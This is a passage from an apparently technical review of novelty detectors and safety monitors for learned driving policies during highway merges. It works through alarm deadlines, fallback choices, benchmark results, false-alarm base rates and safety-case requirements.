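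A check could also adapt its assumptions to each driver. Lubars and colleagues suggest choosing each car's prediction model from a collection, based on how that car has behaved, much as Bouton and colleagues' filter estimates whether a driver is cooperative. A driver who has kept a steady distance for several seconds would get a narrow range of predicted behaviour, and an erratic driver would get a wide one. This would let the check approve more gaps in dense traffic. But a driver who behaves normally until a car tries to merge would also get the narrow range, and the check would approve a merge in front of someone about to accelerate.

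## Whether a warning comes in time and makes the merge safer

A warning helps only if it comes early enough to act on, is right often enough that acting on it does more good than harm, and picks out unfamiliar situations that are dangerous. If a driver starts to behave unusually only after the merge, the ego vehicle is already in the lane before a detector can flag the behavior. Most measurements of these conditions come from tasks other than merging, so some need to be made on merging itself.

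### The last moment to stop

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 25 m/s and 4 m/s², that is 78 m. On the 250 m acceleration lane of the running example, the ego vehicle has to start braking within the first 172 m, which it covers in 6.9 seconds. If the alarm comes later, the vehicle cannot stop before the lane ends at this braking rate. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² extends the deadline to 7.9 seconds.

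Gathering the evidence takes up part of that time. If a detector needs five seconds of unusual movement, as in Gardille and Ahmad's tests, the movement has to begin within 1.9 seconds of the ego vehicle's entry. Computation takes far less time. Mittag and colleagues measured 222 microseconds per transition for PEDM, the detector that compares forecasts with outcomes, and 1.7 microseconds for their own. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York, notes that very few papers give running times and even fewer give the worst case, which safety engineers need.

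The deadline is different once the ego vehicle has crossed into the lane. In dense traffic, the accelerating follower closes the 7.5 m gap behind it in 3.2 seconds. If moving back into the acceleration lane takes 2 seconds, the ego vehicle has to start back within 1.2 seconds of crossing. By the earlier calculation, an ideal test with noisy sensors has a 9% chance of detecting this follower after half a second and an 80% chance after one second. The warning could barely come in time, and only under assumptions that favour the detector.

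The ego vehicle also needs enough ramp left to stop in if it turns back. It returns to the ramp 3.2 seconds after crossing, still at 25 m/s, and must get there before the 6.9-second mark to be able to stop. It therefore has to cross within the first 3.7 seconds, or about 93 m. A policy that uses most of the ramp to look for a good gap will cross too late to return and stop.

### Braking, aborting, continuing or handing over

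The studies of uncertainty and safety filters mostly use braking as the fallback, which is suitable when a stopped vehicle is ahead. On a ramp, braking creates new risks, including being hit by the car behind. If both cars brake equally hard from 25 m/s and the second driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, that driver needs a gap of at least 30 m to avoid a collision. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that rear-end collisions of this kind are frequent in road tests of some automated vehicles.

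The other risk comes when the car sets off again. A car that has stopped at the end of the lane needs 104 m to get back to 25 m/s, and while it accelerates, a main-road car at a constant 25 m/s covers 208 m. The gap behind the ego vehicle therefore has to start at more than 104 m, or 4.2 seconds, but the cars in the running example are only 0.8 seconds apart. After a safe stop, the car may be stranded or may attempt a much worse merge than the one it declined.

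The ego vehicle can avoid both problems by aborting the merge without stopping, as long as some of the merging lane remains ahead. It stays on the ramp, or returns to it, and looks for another gap.

Continuing the merge can be the best choice when the car is mostly in the lane and the danger is behind it. But speeding up helps only if the car ahead leaves room. An ego vehicle that accelerates at 2 m/s² closes a 7.5 m gap to a car ahead that holds a constant speed in 2.7 seconds.

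Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) mentions handing over to a person as the remedy for situations an agent can't handle. If the alarm came 3 seconds into the lane, the person would have 3.9 seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking. If it came after the car had crossed in dense traffic, they would have 1.2 seconds, which is no longer than the reaction time assumed earlier for someone who is already driving.

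Some researchers want the car to work out a fallback while driving. The York review describes FORTRESS, which uses foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) to propose fallback goals for a robot and accepts a plan if it avoids known kinds of failure. This would be hard to do on a ramp, because the right fallback changes within a second or two as the car crosses the lane line.

### Good detectors with late alarms

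*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy and delay. It tests eight detectors on a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166. The nine faults include noisy or delayed readings, a sudden shift in all the readings, an engine command that sticks, and changes in how far the craft moves at each step. The detectors learned from 30 fault-free episodes and were then tested on 20 episodes with each fault.

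The benchmark's main measure is matched-time AUROC. Each faulty episode has a clean twin, which starts from the same random seed but has no fault. The measure compares the detector's scores on the two episodes at the same time step, such as step 300.

This matters because scores can rise during ordinary episodes. Suppose a detector always scores 0.2 early in a flight and 0.5 later, when the movement is harder to predict, whether or not there is a fault. Comparing late scores with early ones from the same faulty episode gives a perfect AUROC of 1. Comparing them with late scores from the clean twin gives 0.5, which is correct because the detector has not detected the fault. One of the eight, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 before this correction and 0.54 after it. The same mistake is easy to make with merging, since the traffic may become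 harder to predict in every merge as the lane runs out.

The table gives averages over the nine faults. The delay runs from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and an episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps, the maximum. The last column gives the share of clean steps that would set off an alarm if the threshold caught 95% of faulty steps.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | Delay in steps | False-positive rate |
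|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Density of familiar states | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Divergence of trajectories | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

PEDM, the detector with the best AUROC, was the slowest to raise an alarm. Much of the delay comes from its threshold, which is the highest score it gave to any held-out familiar transition. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile of familiar scores, so a less extreme score triggers an alarm. PEDM's scores often rose above those of the clean twin but stayed below the threshold until late in the episode, or until the end. When the fault enlarged every movement of the craft, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927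 and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms. The delays can't be converted into seconds on a road, because a lander's step has no equivalent there, but they do show that a developer can't choose a detector for merging by its AUROC.

Small changes were also much harder to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the movements were 2.2 times their normal size, and 0.608 when they were 15% larger than normal.

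### Faults that depend on the agent's own action

In the hardest test, the craft's movements changed only when the policy fired the main engine. PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.636, but its average delay was the full 334 steps, so it effectively never raised an alarm. The cumulative-sum detector was the fastest, at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.470 was slightly worse than guessing.

This fault resembles a driver reacting differently to the ego vehicle, because everything looks normal until the agent takes a particular action and the response is wrong. The comparison is an inference, since Mittag and colleagues did not test traffic. The merge is harder in one respect, because the lander can fire its engine many times and gain evidence each time, while a car usually crosses into the lane once.

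However, the low score may exaggerate the difficulty, because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as faulty, including steps when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the engine fired in a quarter of the steps, a detector that recognised all of those and guessed on the rest would score only 0.625. A test on merging should therefore count only the moments after the ego vehicle has done something the follower could react to.

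The same team's later study has a higher best AUROC, 0.958 across six environments, but this is little evidence about detecting drivers who react to a merge. Its main comparison covers four faults, which are noisy readings, missing readings, shifted readings and stuck controls. Faults tied to a particular action failed the study's screening in four of the six environments. In the lander environment, they failed because the screening requires the action to occur in between 20% and 80% of ordinary steps.

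### Alarms measured against a deadline

A delay in steps is hard to judge without knowing how much delay the system can tolerate. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, measured this for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. The team then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted it as an accident if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm.

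To find the deadline, they replayed every episode that ended in an accident and switched the policy off one step earlier each time, until the accident no longer happened. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. On average, it had to begin between 10 and 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before the deadline, and any alarm in an episode without an accident counted as false. These are the results for PEDM, which comes from the same group:

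| Change to the task | Accidents | Preventable accidents | AUROC | Accidents with a timely alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

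AUROC is a poor predictor of how often a detector warns in time. PEDM had the same AUROC for the sphere and the moving box, but warned in time of 81% of the accidents with one and 29% with the other. On average, PEDM warned in time of 65% of accidents, compared with 52% for a simple nearest-neighbour detector and 55% for one based on sequences of states.

PEDM's 29% is low partly because the fallback only stops the arm. The percentages match counts over all the accidents, including the 41 with the moving box that stopping the arm could not have prevented. If they were calculated that way, no detector could have scored above 40%, and PEDM gave a timely warning of about 20 of the 27 preventable accidents. A more active fallback might have prevented some of the other 41. The choice of fallback would matter even more on a ramp, where a car that does nothing continues at 25 m/s towards the end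 of the lane.

The replay method would suit merging well. A developer could train a policy among followers who make room, then replace some of them with followers who behave the same way until the ego vehicle crosses the line and then accelerate. Each of these merges would also be run with an ordinary follower and the same random seed. For every crash, the simulator would step backward to find the last moment at which each of three responses (braking, returning to the ramp or speeding up) could still prevent it. If most alarms come before the latest of these three moments, with human reaction times and realistic sensor noise, detection is fast enough. Otherwise, only a policy or a check that leaves room for such a follower before crossing can help. The experiment would have to cover several ramp lengths, since a detector that is too slow for a 250 m ramp might be fast enough for a 400 m one.

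### One novel merge in a thousand

Even a timely alarm may be a mistake, and when novel merges are rare, most alarms are. Suppose 1 merge in 1,000 is novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel merges and misfires on 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 merges, there are 100 novel ones, which set off 95 alarms. The other 99,900 set off 4,995. The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 0.019

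or about 2%. The result depends on how common novel merges are as well as on the detector, which catches 95% of novel merges in every row below:

| Novel merges | Misfires in ordinary merges | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 68% |

The bottom row might describe a car's first week in a country where people drive differently. Two in three of the detector's warnings are correct there, although nearly all of its warnings are false in the car's home country.

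For about half of a detector's alarms to be correct when 1 merge in 1,000 is novel, it can raise false alarms in only 0.1% of ordinary merges. With 100 decisions per merge and independent errors, that allows one false alarm in 100,000 decisions. The detectors in the lander tests had far higher false-alarm rates. At a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, the two best detectors flagged 38% of clean steps, and for the fault tied to the main engine, every detector flagged at least 76%.

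A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. Most smoke alarm alerts are false, but people keep the alarms because a false alert does little harm. On a ramp, the harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Suppose the policy alone would crash in 20% of novel merges, and a timely fallback cuts that to 5%. Over 100,000 merges, the 95 correct alarms then prevent about 14 crashes. If one in 350 unnecessary stops on the ramp causes a crash, the 4,995 false alarms cause about 14 crashes, which cancels the benefit. If unnecessary stops cause crashes more often than that, the car is safer without the detector.

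The York review argues that a low rate of missed cases matters more for safety than a high AUROC. It adds that too many false alarms would slow a system down and make its operators distrust it. A passenger whose car stops on one ramp in 20 for no visible reason would probably switch the system off.

A milder first response would make false alarms less disruptive. If an alarm comes 3 seconds after entry and the ego vehicle eases off at 1 m/s² until it reaches 22 m/s, the last moment to stop moves from 6.9 to 8.0 seconds. That gives the detector another second to confirm or withdraw its alarm. The drawback, even with this gentle response, is that the vehicle merges 3 m/s slower than the traffic, so a follower who doesn't slow down closes 7.5 m in 2.5 seconds, which matters in dense traffic.

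A developer can judge whether a detector's false alarms are tolerable by measuring how often it interrupts ordinary merges, how often those interruptions lead to a crash or leave the car stuck, and how often novel merges occur. Simulators can supply enough data for the first two, since a developer who sees no false alarm in 3,000 independent merges can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The simulation would need other vehicles on the ramp, because a car that stops on an empty ramp can't be hit from behind. The frequency of novel merges has to be measured on real ramps, and it will differ from one road to the next.

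### New situations that are harmless

All these calculations treat a correct alarm as useful, which holds only if novel merges are dangerous. A Fraunhofer article calls this the "everything new is dangerous" assumption. It replaces the hard question of which situations the agent can handle with the easier question of which ones it knows. In the article's example, a larger cube and a sphere are both new to a robot that has learned to stack cubes, but it can still stack the larger cube. The article acknowledges that the assumption is quite limiting for this reason.

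In the robot-arm experiment, 302 of the 500 episodes with a changed task passed without an accident. A perfect novelty detector would have raised an alarm in all 302, and the study's safety measure would have counted every one as false. PEDM's false-alarm rate for the sphere was nearly 100% because it recognised the change, and the change did no harm in 64 of 100 episodes. Haider and colleagues conclude that novelty detection is sensitive but not specific, and that it can't be used to tell whether a new situation poses a threat.

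Some novelty is irrelevant to the task. The York review describes a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A detector may raise an alarm under a black ceiling, although the colour does not affect the robot's path. On a motorway, an unusual convoy three lanes away could also trigger a detector that scores the whole scene. A detector that scores only the vehicles around the target gap would raise fewer pointless alarms, but its designer would have to decide in advance which vehicles matter.

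A merge can also be dangerous in familiar traffic. The York review separates three sources of error: situations outside the conditions the system was designed for, situations within those conditions that the training data barely covers, and well-covered situations in which the model is still wrong. A novelty detector might detect the first two but cannot detect the third.

Supporters of detectors can answer that novelty is the best evidence available when nobody has a model of the danger. A check that predicts collisions has to make assumptions about the follower, and an alarm is at least a sign that those assumptions may no longer hold. This is a good argument for making the check stricter after an alarm, for example by allowing for harder acceleration by the follower, but a weaker one for stopping the car whenever something is new.

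### A better driver with a less useful monitor

Combining varied training with a warning system does not necessarily give the full benefit of both, as a 2022 simulation by Terrosi and colleagues shows.

Researchers trained a driving policy in CARLA, a simulated city, and saved five versions during training. They used the same safety monitor for all five. It tracked objects ahead with a laser scanner and braked if the car came too close, but it did not detect novel traffic. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the crashes with the monitor active for the last two seconds to see which ones it could prevent. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

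| Policy and traffic | Crashes per km, policy alone | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version, 15 other vehicles | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Fifth version, 15 other vehicles | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Second version, 30 other vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth version, 30 other vehicles | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the later policy crashed 26% less often than the earlier one when each drove alone, but 18% more often when each had the monitor. Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway, and those that remained were harder for it to prevent. A developer who measured the monitor with the second version of the policy and assumed it would work equally well with the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across four levels of difficulty.

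These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur. They make no claim about how common it is. Their set-up also favoured the monitor, which could brake only when a crash was already about to happen, so false alarms could not cause accidents as they could on a real road.

Something similar could well happen in merging. Training on a wider range of speeds and densities should remove the crashes that are easiest for a detector to predict, because those conditions are visible in a single observation. The remaining crashes would more often involve a follower who looks ordinary until the ego vehicle crosses the lane line. The policy would crash less often, but the detector would catch a smaller share of the crashes that remain.

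### What a safety argument would require

Engineers who want approval for a safety-critical system usually write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The York review describes the steps when part of the system is learned. The developer defines the operating conditions, derives safety requirements for the whole vehicle, and works out what each component must do for the vehicle to meet them. Independent testers then verify the learned model. After deployment, the vehicle must monitor whether the original assumptions still hold and have a planned response to every kind of alarm.

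For a merging policy, the operating conditions would include the length of the ramp, the speed and density of the traffic, and the types of vehicle. Drivers' reactions are much harder to write down. A requirement for the whole vehicle might be a maximum number of crashes per million merges, which can't be calculated from the detector's AUROC. The York review criticises this gap. Most research on detection measures how unfamiliar data affects the learned component but not how it affects the vehicle, and some papers treat "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" as the same thing.

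Haider and colleagues add that, to support the argument, the developer has to understand which kinds of unfamiliar situation are likely, show that the detector finds them, and show that the threshold and the fallback together reduce the overall failure rate. Tests of detectors on standard control tasks provide evidence mainly for the second requirement. Hart and Knoll's test of a merging policy in altered copies of the scene comes closer to the third because it reports what happened to the car, but it checks for danger and doesn't measure novelty.

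A test of whether novelty is a useful sign of danger would run the same familiar and novel merges under four conditions. In the first, the policy drives alone. In the second, a novelty detector can trigger a fallback. In the third, a collision predictor triggers the same fallback, with its threshold set to produce as many alarms per merge as the novelty detector. In the fourth, the alarms come at random, at the same rate and at similar points along the ramp. The results would count crashes, merges not completed before the lane ends, and collisions caused by the fallback. The developer would have to repeat the experiment after each round of training, given what happened to the monitor in CARLA.

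The comparison includes random alarms because a car that brakes more often may crash less, regardless of why it brakes. If random alarms prevent as many crashes as the novelty detector, the detector adds nothing beyond general caution, which a developer could get more simply by training the policy to merge only into larger gaps.
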